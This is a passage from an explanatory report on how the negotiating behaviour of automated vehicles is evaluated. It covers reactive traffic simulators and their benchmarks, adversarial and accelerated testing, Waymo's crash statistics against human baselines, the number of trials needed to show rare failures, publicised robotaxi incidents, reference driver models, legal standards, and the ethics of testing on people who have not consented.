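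In one scenario, the automated vehicle leaves a slip road earlier than in the recording, and the driver behind has to make room. With TrajTok, the simulated driver slows in time. With CATK, the driver slows too little and hits the vehicle. With CTG, the driver continues almost as in the recording and also hits it.

Collision counts can overrate a simulated driver that avoids crashes by moving in ways no real car would. MTR turned more sharply than the benchmark's limit in 14% of steps, compared with 4–5% for the token-based simulators and 0.2% for VBD. SMART exceeded the limit on acceleration and braking three times as often as TrajTok, but the two had almost the same number of collisions, so implausibly hard braking probably doesn't explain their lead.

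Zhang and colleagues conclude that better realism doesn't necessarily mean better responses. MTR's results support this, since its paths were the furthest from the recordings but it had less than a quarter as many collisions as CTG. They also point out that CATK beat SMART on realism but responded slightly worse. That difference is about two collisions in 2,636 scenarios, which is too small to support any conclusion. TrajTok had only about three fewer collisions than SMART, and several of the benchmark's developers also developed TrajTok, which won Waymo's 2025 challenge.

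Realism and reactivity are somewhat correlated. The three simulators closest to the recordings also had the fewest collisions and risky approaches. Six simulators are too few to show how strong the relationship is, but a developer choosing among several good ones still needs to test their responses directly.

The two kinds of test can favour opposite settings. The main results come from simulated drivers who revise their plans twice a second. Zhang and colleagues found that collisions generally fell when drivers revised more than once a second, because they saw sooner what the vehicle was doing. But earlier research on Waymo's challenge found that realism was highest when drivers revised less than once every two seconds, because small errors build up with each revision. Waymo requires more frequent revision than that, but a developer who tunes only for realism still has a reason to make simulated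 drivers slower to respond.

In ReactSim-Bench, the automated vehicle never changes its path, whether a simulated driver yields cleanly or yields, hesitates and then goes. The benchmark therefore covers only one side of a negotiation. It can't test whether two parties can settle who goes first, because that requires both to be able to respond.

### An interactive world model

In *Making the World React Realistically* (November 2026), Hu, Chang and colleagues tested a simulator in which the self-driving vehicle and other drivers respond to each other. The simulator is an interactive world model, which generates both the other drivers' movements and the vehicle's camera images. The planner, Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, saw only the generated images from the front camera. The test used 288 six-second scenarios from a set of rare situations in which planners had failed.

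Each time a simulated driver sped up or slowed down, the researchers measured the time to collision at the start, the peak acceleration or braking, and the relative speed at the end. They then compared these values with those of the recorded drivers. In the table, 100% overlap would mean that the two sets of values had identical distributions.

| Simulator | Overlap in timing | Overlap in peak acceleration | Collisions | Distance travelled |
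|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 98% | 87% | 9.7% | 28.1 m |
| World Engine | 95% | 58% | 10.4% | 25.9 m |
| RealEngine | 86% | 43% | 12.7% | 20.3 m |
| OmniNWM | 75% | 15% | 23.1% | 14.7 m |
| Recorded drivers | – | – | 3.5% | 27.7 m |

World Engine's simulated drivers reacted at about the right time but braked twice as hard as real ones, with a typical peak deceleration of 4.7 metres per second squared instead of 2.3. RealEngine's simulated drivers slowed down in 73% of these moments, compared with 46% in the recordings. Either error would mislead someone testing a planner, because braking too hard opens gaps that real drivers would not, and braking too often makes an assertive planner look safer than it is.

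The 3.5% for recorded drivers counts cases where the boxes marking two vehicles overlap in the data, so it isn't a real crash rate. Some of the simulated collisions may also be measurement errors, but the best simulator's rate is still nearly three times as high.

Hu and colleagues first trained their simulated drivers to imitate people. These drivers braked too often when a planner drove among them, so the team trained them further with the planner present. The share of moments in which they slowed down then fell from 66% to 50%. This training rewarded matching the same three measurements that the test used, though on different recordings. The results show that the match carries over to new scenes, but they aren't independent evidence of realism. A simulator could also match all three distributions even if the wrong drivers yielded, because the comparison pools all the drivers instead of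 checking each encounter.

The simulator also draws brake lights and indicators that match what each driver is about to do. Switching them on changed Alpamayo's path by more than 10 centimetres in 24% of scenarios, and openpilot's, another driving system, in 22%. A simulator whose cars have lights that never turn on therefore leaves out a cue that at least some planners use. A test that gives the planner only positions and speeds, or a description in words, would not show this effect.

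### Adversarial and accelerated tests

Most simulated encounters are uneventful, like most real ones, so engineers look for ways to find a planner's failures faster. In adversarial testing, software controls another road user to make the tested vehicle fail. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues steered one car in each scene towards a collision with the tested vehicle, while guiding it to stay on the road and avoid hitting anyone else. The steered car hit the tested vehicle in 42% of cases with AutoWorld, compared with 36% with Nexus. The rate of other, unintended collisions was 7% with AutoWorld and 24% with Nexus, so AutoWorld's scenes stayed closer to normal traffic.

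A high collision rate makes an adversarial test efficient, but it doesn't mean that the planner is bad. A car that swerves into the self-driving vehicle from one metre away will hit it whatever the planner does. A crash is evidence of a fault only if a competent driver could have avoided it, so engineers need to replay each crash with a good reference driver or limit how the attacking car can move.

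A milder approach is to make all the simulated drivers more aggressive. In a set of dense scenes, Apollo World's simulated drivers collided with the vehicle in 2.1% of encounters at the most conservative setting, 3.8% at the default and 15.6% at the most aggressive. To forecast a collision rate from these figures, engineers would have to know how common each kind of driver is. If 5% of drivers matched the most aggressive setting and the rest matched the default, the rate would be 4.4%. If 30% did, it would be 7.3%.

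In accelerated testing, engineers make dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation, then correct for the change. Suppose one driver in 1,000 fails to yield when they should, and the planner crashes in 10% of those encounters. The true crash rate is 1 in 10,000, so an ordinary simulation needs about 100,000 runs to produce ten crashes. If engineers make half of the simulated drivers fail to yield, ten crashes take only about 200 runs. These drivers are now 500 times as common as on the road, so the engineers divide the simulated crash rate of 10 in 200 by 500 to get the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

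Making dangerous behavior more common in simulation saves a great deal of computing, but the estimated crash rate is only as accurate as the figure used for how often real drivers behave that way. If engineers assume that one driver in 1,000 fails to yield and the real figure is one in 200, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. The method also covers only the dangers that engineers chose to make more common. If they never vary how long a pedestrian hesitates, they will find no failures caused by hesitation.

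### Testing a planner against its own assumptions

All these methods can fail together if the simulator and the planner use the same wrong model of how people behave. Suppose the planner assumes that B will yield 96% of the time when A goes, the misleading figure from the 100 recorded encounters described earlier, and the simulator uses the same model to move B. Car A goes every time, B yields in 96% of runs, and A loses 4 seconds on average, less than the 4.96 seconds it would lose by yielding, so the simulation appears to confirm the planner's choice. More runs would not reveal that drivers who aren't already braking yield far less often.

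The problem can arise even when the two models are different. Several planners described earlier use SMART to forecast how others will respond, and SMART is also a popular base for simulated traffic. Two models trained on the same recordings can also learn the same false link between a driver going and the other car yielding. Hu and colleagues also adjusted their simulated drivers with a particular planner in the loop, so those drivers may react less realistically to a planner that moves differently.

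Engineers can check whether a planner depends on a particular driver model by testing it in several traffic simulations built from different data and assumptions. A planner that does well only with the driver model it uses for its own forecasts has probably learned to exploit that model.

Several models can still share an error, so engineers also have to check the simulated drivers against people. Experiments that set the vehicle's behaviour suit this well. In the New York simulator, the automated car crossed first in 95% of trials when it never yielded, 42% when it imitated human drivers and 24% when it always yielded. Engineers can put simulated drivers in the same junctions with the same three versions of the car. If the version that never yields goes first in only 60% of trials, or the version that always yields goes first in as many as 60%, the simulator will give inaccurate results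 for how any planner negotiates there.

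## Judging interactions on public roads

On public roads the other drivers and pedestrians are real, so engineers no longer have to model their responses. But companies publish little about ordinary encounters, and the most complete public records cover crashes. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. Researchers also need the vehicles' mileage to calculate a crash rate, but no national rule requires companies to disclose it. Waymo is the only US operator whose published mileage allows a proper comparison.

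### Waymo's crash record

According to Waymo, its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares the number of crashes that injured anyone, regardless of fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The totals in the last row come from the published rates.

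| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All types, including others | about 1,023 | about 182 | −82% |

Disputes over right of way are most likely to show up as junction crashes, where the reduction is largest. The latest peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covering 56.7 million miles, found the same. Front-to-rear crashes fell least and now make up nearly half of the company's injury crashes.

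The "expected" column depends on several choices. Waymo's researchers build it as follows:

1. They take police-reported crashes and total miles driven from the counties where Waymo operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's own record is of the second kind.
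3. They allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police, so 68 reported crashes count as 100.
4. They give more weight to the parts of each county where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

The human figures cover everyone driving in the area, and the weighting only approximates Waymo's routes. Quartz (2026) therefore overstated the match when it described an earlier release of these figures as a comparison with human drivers on "identical routes".

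Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, approached the reporting problem from the other side. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Instead of raising the human count, they read the companies' crash descriptions and dropped any incident that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. That left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. For injury crashes the two methods can be set side by side:

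| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's figures, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Teoh and colleagues, to December 2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

Waymo's method gives rates about two and a half times as high for both groups, but the difference between the groups is almost the same. This is good evidence that the overall reduction is real and not a result of how either team counted.

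The evidence on cyclists is less settled. Teoh and colleagues found three cyclist crashes, which makes Waymo's rate 19% higher than the human one, but with so few cases the true rate could be between 62% lower and nearly four times as high. The two teams also used very different human rates. Waymo expects human drivers to injure a cyclist about 0.24 times per million miles, while the IIHS figure for all reported cyclist crashes is 0.05. One likely reason is that the IIHS comparison for San Francisco includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city. Applying the IIHS rates, corrected for unreported crashes, to Waymo's 271.3 million miles lowers the expected number of cyclist crashes from 65 to about 20, and Waymo's reduction from 86% to 55%. For pedestrians, the same change lowers the reduction from 93% to 79%. Weighting by location is the right kind of correction,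 but the cyclist result depends heavily on it.

Waymo announced in September 2026 that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. That figure is the difference between the two totals, and it assumes that human drivers would otherwise have driven every one of those miles. But 31 of the 64 vehicles in the IIHS sample had nobody on board, and some of that driving might not have replaced anyone's journey. If a fifth of the miles were extra traffic, the number of crashes avoided would be about 636. Empty vehicles also have no occupants to injure, which accounts for about 42% of the apparent gap in how often crashes cause injury, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a study of automated driving systems (ADS) from all US operators.

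Raw crash counts can make a growing fleet seem less safe even when its crash rate is falling. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as its fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell.

### What the mix of crashes suggests about negotiation

Jang avoided the need for mileage data by comparing the types of crashes that automated vehicles and human drivers have. A language model sorted the companies' written crash descriptions into the categories that federal researchers use for human crashes. Collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. The driverless share was between 23% and 46% of the human share, depending on which incidents counted as reportable.

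The share of turning crashes could fall because other crashes became more common, even if the vehicles turned no better. Waymo's figures make that unlikely, since its junction crashes also fell per mile. The coding of crashes is a weaker point. When Jang skipped the language model and counted every left turn or U-turn as a possible turning crash, the share for automated vehicles was still below that for human drivers in most comparisons, but it was higher when the human crashes were weighted to resemble the conditions in which automated vehicles drive.

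More telling for negotiation is what the automated vehicle was doing at the moment of impact. The table shows how often it was stationary.

| Type of crash | Automated vehicle stationary | Human-driven vehicle stationary |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing paths, both going straight | 20% | 0.4% |
| Turning into another vehicle's path | 42% | 5% |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 65% | 6% |
| Rear-end | 52% | 65% |

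When another driver hits a stopped self-driving vehicle, the vehicle may have stopped because it detected a hazard, or it may have helped to cause the crash by stopping somewhere drivers did not expect, such as halfway through a junction. The table records both cases the same way. The robotaxis that stopped beside pedestrians, and then moved off just as the pedestrians did, show that the second explanation is a real possibility.

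Rear-end crashes raise a similar doubt. In the two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS sample, Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead twice, and other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times. The rate of running into the vehicle ahead is 91% below the human rate. The rate of being hit from behind is 40% below, but the uncertainty runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so it may not be lower. We would expect some of this difference, because a vehicle controls the distance to the car in front but not the distance behind. However, a vehicle whose planner brakes hard for every pedestrian it is unsure about would also be hit from behind, and the driver behind would usually be legally at fault.

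Jang argues that the data show no sign of abrupt braking, because automated vehicles were not stationary unusually often when the rear-end crashes happened. This is a poor test, because a car that brakes suddenly is often still moving when the driver behind hits it. In these crashes, 48% of the automated vehicles were moving, compared with 35% of the human-driven ones. A better test would compare how hard each vehicle was braking in the seconds before impact.

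How a crash is classified also depends on who describes it. The recorded damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the language model, using the operators' descriptions, classified only 7 of them that way. Jang therefore used the structured damage fields for the rear-end results.

These findings do not extend to robotaxis in general. About four fifths of the driverless crashes Jang compared with human ones were Waymo's. Most of the rest came from Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Side-on collisions made up 29% of Cruise's driverless crashes in the IIHS sample, compared with 17% of Waymo's. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell whether it had more of these collisions per mile.

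### What never reaches a crash report

If a robotaxi stops in a junction for a minute and holds up eight drivers, or pulls out and makes an approaching driver brake hard, nobody reports it. If that driver swerves and hits a parked van without touching the robotaxi, Waymo leaves the crash out when it compares itself with human drivers. This exclusion is sound because police records do not list vehicles that nothing touched, so similar crashes caused by human drivers are not counted against them either. As a result, neither rate includes the harm a driver causes by forcing others to react without touching them.

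Fewer crashes could therefore reflect good negotiation by the vehicle, or other people doing most of the work of avoiding collisions. Crashes are also too rare for their counts to show a change quickly. Suppose a robotaxi makes someone brake hard in 1 of every 1,000 left turns, and 1 in 1,000 of those hard stops ends in a collision. Over 100,000 turns there will be about 100 hard stops and, nine times out of ten, no collision. If a software update doubles the rate of hard stops, an engineer will count about 200 over the same number of turns, but most likely still no crashes. Crash counts are therefore a particular problem for judging Waymo's move to a more assertive style, since its effects on other drivers would appear first in their braking.

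### How many turns are enough

Rare failures need a great many trials. Suppose a company wants to show that its vehicle fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 left turns. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of *n* turns without a failure would be

(1 − 1/100,000)^*n*.

A vehicle that fails on 1 in 100,000 turns has about a 5% chance of completing 300,000 turns without failing. So if the vehicle completes that many without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. Any failure along the way raises the number of turns required.

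| Failures seen | Turns needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 1,051,000 |

A vehicle can also meet the requirement and still not pass the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 200,000 turns, half the rate allowed, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 turns without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 5.8 million.

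The IIHS researchers found no fatal Waymo crash in 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas would be expected to be in about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, with about a one-in-three chance of having none, so Waymo's record alone is very weak evidence that its cars are less likely to be in fatal crashes.

A large fleet can quickly accumulate 300,000 trials of an everyday manoeuvre. A thousand vehicles that each make 20 such turns a day need 15 days. If the whole fleet meets an unusual situation only once a day, the same number of trials would take more than 800 years.

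Software updates complicate this, because the earlier turns tested a different version. Even if the new version behaves exactly as the old one did in 98% of turns, the company has to drive as far to test the change as it would if it discarded the earlier results and started again. Only 2% of future turns test the new behaviour, so 300,000 turns contain 6,000 useful ones. If none of those fails, the failure rate within the changed turns is below about 1 in 2,000, and 2% of that is 1 in 100,000 overall. Starting again would also take 300,000 turns without a failure to reach that figure. The same holds for any percentage, because when an update changes fewer turns, each failure among them matters less, but they take longer to collect.

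Engineers can shorten the wait by running both versions on recorded approaches, picking out the turns where the decisions differ, and staging 6,000 encounters of that kind on a test track or in simulation. In simulation, the result depends on how realistically the other drivers respond.

The arithmetic is also valid only if failures are independent. A fault that stops one vehicle at a dark traffic light will probably stop every vehicle that reaches one, so many failures could happen on the same evening.

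### School buses, dark signals and police officers

Some of Waymo's most public failures have come where people or temporary signals override the usual traffic rules. In August 2026, The Star's "Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches" reported that Waymo's vehicles, by then in 15 US cities, kept encountering situations they were not prepared to handle.

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove round a stopped bus while children were getting off. The company said that the bus had partly blocked the driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and sign were not visible from there. If so, perception failed first, although a cautious driver might guess why a school bus had stopped across a driveway. Austin's school district then reported 19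 illegal passes, some of them after Waymo had updated its software. Waymo issued a software recall that December. One blocked view cannot easily explain repeated passes, but the passes alone do not show whether the software misread the signals or misapplied the rule.

During the power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, some Waymo vehicles added to congestion while they waited for remote workers to confirm that it was safe to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. Drivers are supposed to treat such junctions as four-way stops. Waymo said afterwards that its vehicles were designed to follow this rule and had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the vehicles sometimes sent requests for confirmation, and with so many junctions dark at once, a backlog formed.

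Remote assistance was the bottleneck here. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 10 requests a minute, nobody waits. At 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour the next vehicle in the queue will wait 15 minutes. A system that handles isolated requests well can fail badly when the same problem causes every vehicle to request help, which is also when other drivers most need traffic to keep moving.

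On California freeways, police sometimes create a gap in traffic by weaving a patrol car slowly across all the lanes with its lights on. Drivers stay behind it, usually without knowing of any rule that requires it. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* describes a Waymo that tried to get past one of these rolling roadblocks until the officer held it back. The Waymo had presumably detected the patrol car, since it did not hit it. But it seems to have treated the patrol car as a slow vehicle to overtake and failed to infer that the officer wanted everyone to stay behind.

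California regulators banned Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways in November 2026, citing this incident and poor behaviour around closed lanes and construction zones. On 18 November the company suspended freeway driving across the country. Two days later it issued a recall, carried out as a software update, over how its vehicles handled closed freeway lanes and junctions where an officer or city worker directs traffic by hand. Waymo's favourable crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it doesn't measure safety on freeways.

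At a junction where someone is directing traffic by hand, the vehicle has to see the gesture, work out whom it is meant for and decide whether it overrides a red light. Hogan asks what should happen if the person waving a car through is not a police officer. A human driver would look at the person's uniform, where they are standing and whether other drivers are obeying. A vehicle would be easy to misdirect into cross traffic if it followed every wave, but it would block the junction if it ignored them all. Nothing published so far identifies which step failed in the incidents behind this part of the recall.

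### Comparison with a model driver

The crash figures above compare robotaxis with all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's announcement, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), that "on a limited scale" the cars are safer than such drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that these figures compare the cars with how people actually drive, and that one could equally compare them with how well a person could drive.

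Researchers can compare an automated vehicle with a reference model, a simulated driver with fixed abilities. Waymo has used one called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), which represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. Real drivers don't always meet this standard. Engineers put the model and the automated vehicle into the same simulated emergency and compare the results. They cannot easily estimate a crash rate per mile for the model, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

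The guidance in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes a simple model of how a driver responds when another car cuts in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, 0.75 seconds to react, and another 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

- Before braking starts, the gap shrinks by 1.15 × 10, or 11.5 metres.
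- While the braking builds up, it shrinks by another 5.5 metres.
- At full braking, it shrinks by 3.9 metres more before the two speeds match.

The model driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid a crash. An automated vehicle that hits a car cutting in 25 metres ahead has done worse than the model driver, but with a gap of 15 metres the model driver would have crashed too.

In June 2026 Waymo introduced a newer virtual driver called ReD. Dent (2026), in *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*, reports that the company likened it to a behavioural crash dummy. Just as a crash dummy lets engineers repeat an impact with the same body, a model driver lets them repeat an emergency with the same reactions. The model is only as useful as those reactions are realistic. A company that builds its own benchmark also has some interest in how demanding it is, so outsiders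 need to be able to test the model against recorded human responses.

A model that reacts only to emergencies also starts too late to be useful for judging negotiation. In the cut-in example, engineers can use it to check whether the vehicle should have stopped in time, but not whether the vehicle had encouraged the other driver to cut in by leaving a gap for the previous ten seconds. At a four-way stop there may be no emergency at all. A reference model for interaction would also need to estimate when a careful driver would have gone. Engineers could then compare that wait with the robotaxi's. If the model goes after two seconds and the robotaxi after nine, the robotaxi has a fault that no measure of collision avoidance will detect.

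### Legal standards

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than that of the average driver and resembles the one courts already apply to people accused of careless driving. It does not specify how to measure competence when both parties could reasonably have gone first. In Britain, a person also commits an offence by driving without reasonable consideration for others, which can include merely inconveniencing them. A safety standard does not clearly cover a vehicle that never endangers anyone but regularly blocks the road.

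The UN's lane-keeping regulation is more specific but narrower. It applies only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate the two directions of traffic. A 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added automated lane changes. Whether a lane change is acceptable depends partly on how hard a driver approaching from behind would have to brake, so the regulation does limit what a vehicle may impose on someone else. It has no equivalent limit for a pedestrian at a crossing or two cars at a junction. Governments including those of Britain, China, Japan and the United States have also worked together on a broader UN regulation for automated driving systems.

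US federal rules concentrate on reporting. Teoh and colleagues explain that NHTSA's order at first covered almost any physical contact, as well as incidents in which an automated vehicle was alleged to have contributed. Since 16 June 2025 it has applied damage thresholds closer to those for police reports. This makes crashes easier to compare and removes many trivial scrapes from the data, but minor contacts were also one of the few public sources of evidence of failed negotiation. The researchers recommend that companies be required to report their mileage by month, place and type of operation.

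Traffic enforcement can identify some failures that cause no crash. Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, police can send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic rule. Before that, officers who stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn had no driver to ticket. Over time, these notices could be used to count failures to yield, but only those an officer sees.

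### Testing on people who have not agreed to it

Unlike robotaxi passengers, who accept the company's terms, pedestrians and other drivers have not agreed to interact with its vehicles. They can avoid doing so only by staying at home.

One reply is that all driving imposes risk on people who have not consented to it, and learner drivers practise on public roads every day. A self-driving fleet differs in scale, because one software update can change how thousands of vehicles treat pedestrians overnight, and in purpose, because a company gains commercially from what it learns. But if robotaxis injure far fewer people than the drivers they replace, keeping them off the road also exposes people to a risk they did not choose.

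That argument depends on evidence that a company does not have when it starts. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In 2023 a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The argument also relies on averages. Pedestrians as a group may be safer while cyclists gain much less, and the cyclists have no say in the tradeoff.

Medical research offers a partial model for testing on people who have not consented. US regulators allow some trials of emergency treatment on unconscious patients, but researchers must first consult the communities where the trial will take place, tell the public about the risks and appoint an independent committee to monitor the results. Before entering a city, an operator could similarly publish what it will test, agree to let outsiders see the results and agree on what would make it stop. Honest reporting matters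 most, because people who had no chance to refuse a test cannot object to it afterward if they don't know what happened. NHTSA took action against Cruise for failing to report the dragging crash fully.

Experiments that randomly vary a vehicle's behaviour need more care than ordinary service. Researchers have already run similar experiments on unsuspecting drivers, using the trained pedestrians described earlier. If a company randomly made its vehicles wait either one second or two at a four-way stop, both waits would be within the range of normal driving and nobody would face much added danger. Randomly varying how closely vehicles approach people on a crossing would be harder to justify, even if the expected number of injuries were small, because the experiment would depend on frightening people.
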